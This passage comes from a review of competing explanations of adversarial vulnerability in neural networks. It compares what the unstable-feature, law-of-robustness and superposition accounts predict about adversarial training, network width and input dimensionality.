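Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether a vulnerable region exists near an input from whether a given attack can reach it. The theorems about spheres and cubes concern only whether the region exists, while the linear explanation is mostly about whether an attack can reach it.

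The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about how to make networks more stable. If test error alone determined stability, as it nearly did on the spheres, any method that made a network more stable would also make it more accurate. But adversarial training on photographs usually makes networks more stable and less accurate. If unstable features were the whole cause, making a network stable would mean giving up the accuracy those features provide, and Nakkiran's perturbations would not exist. The proofs about gradient training suggest that a different training method could produce a stable network from the same data, at least where the data allow one.

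The law of robustness and the superposition account both predict that stability should be easier to achieve in larger networks, which have more parameters to fit the data smoothly and more room to keep features apart. Consistent with this, wider networks have lower robust error. Only the superposition account predicts that reducing the overlap between features would make a network more stable even if its size stayed the same, and so far researchers have been able to test this only in toy networks.

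Salvatore and colleagues argued that unstable features cannot explain why robust networks accept images in fewer dimensions overall. But a network that stops relying on many faint patterns might well accept fewer kinds of noise, so the two accounts may describe the same change. Training networks to reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial examples, could separate the two accounts. If robust accuracy did not improve, the fall in dimension would be a consequence of stability, not its cause.
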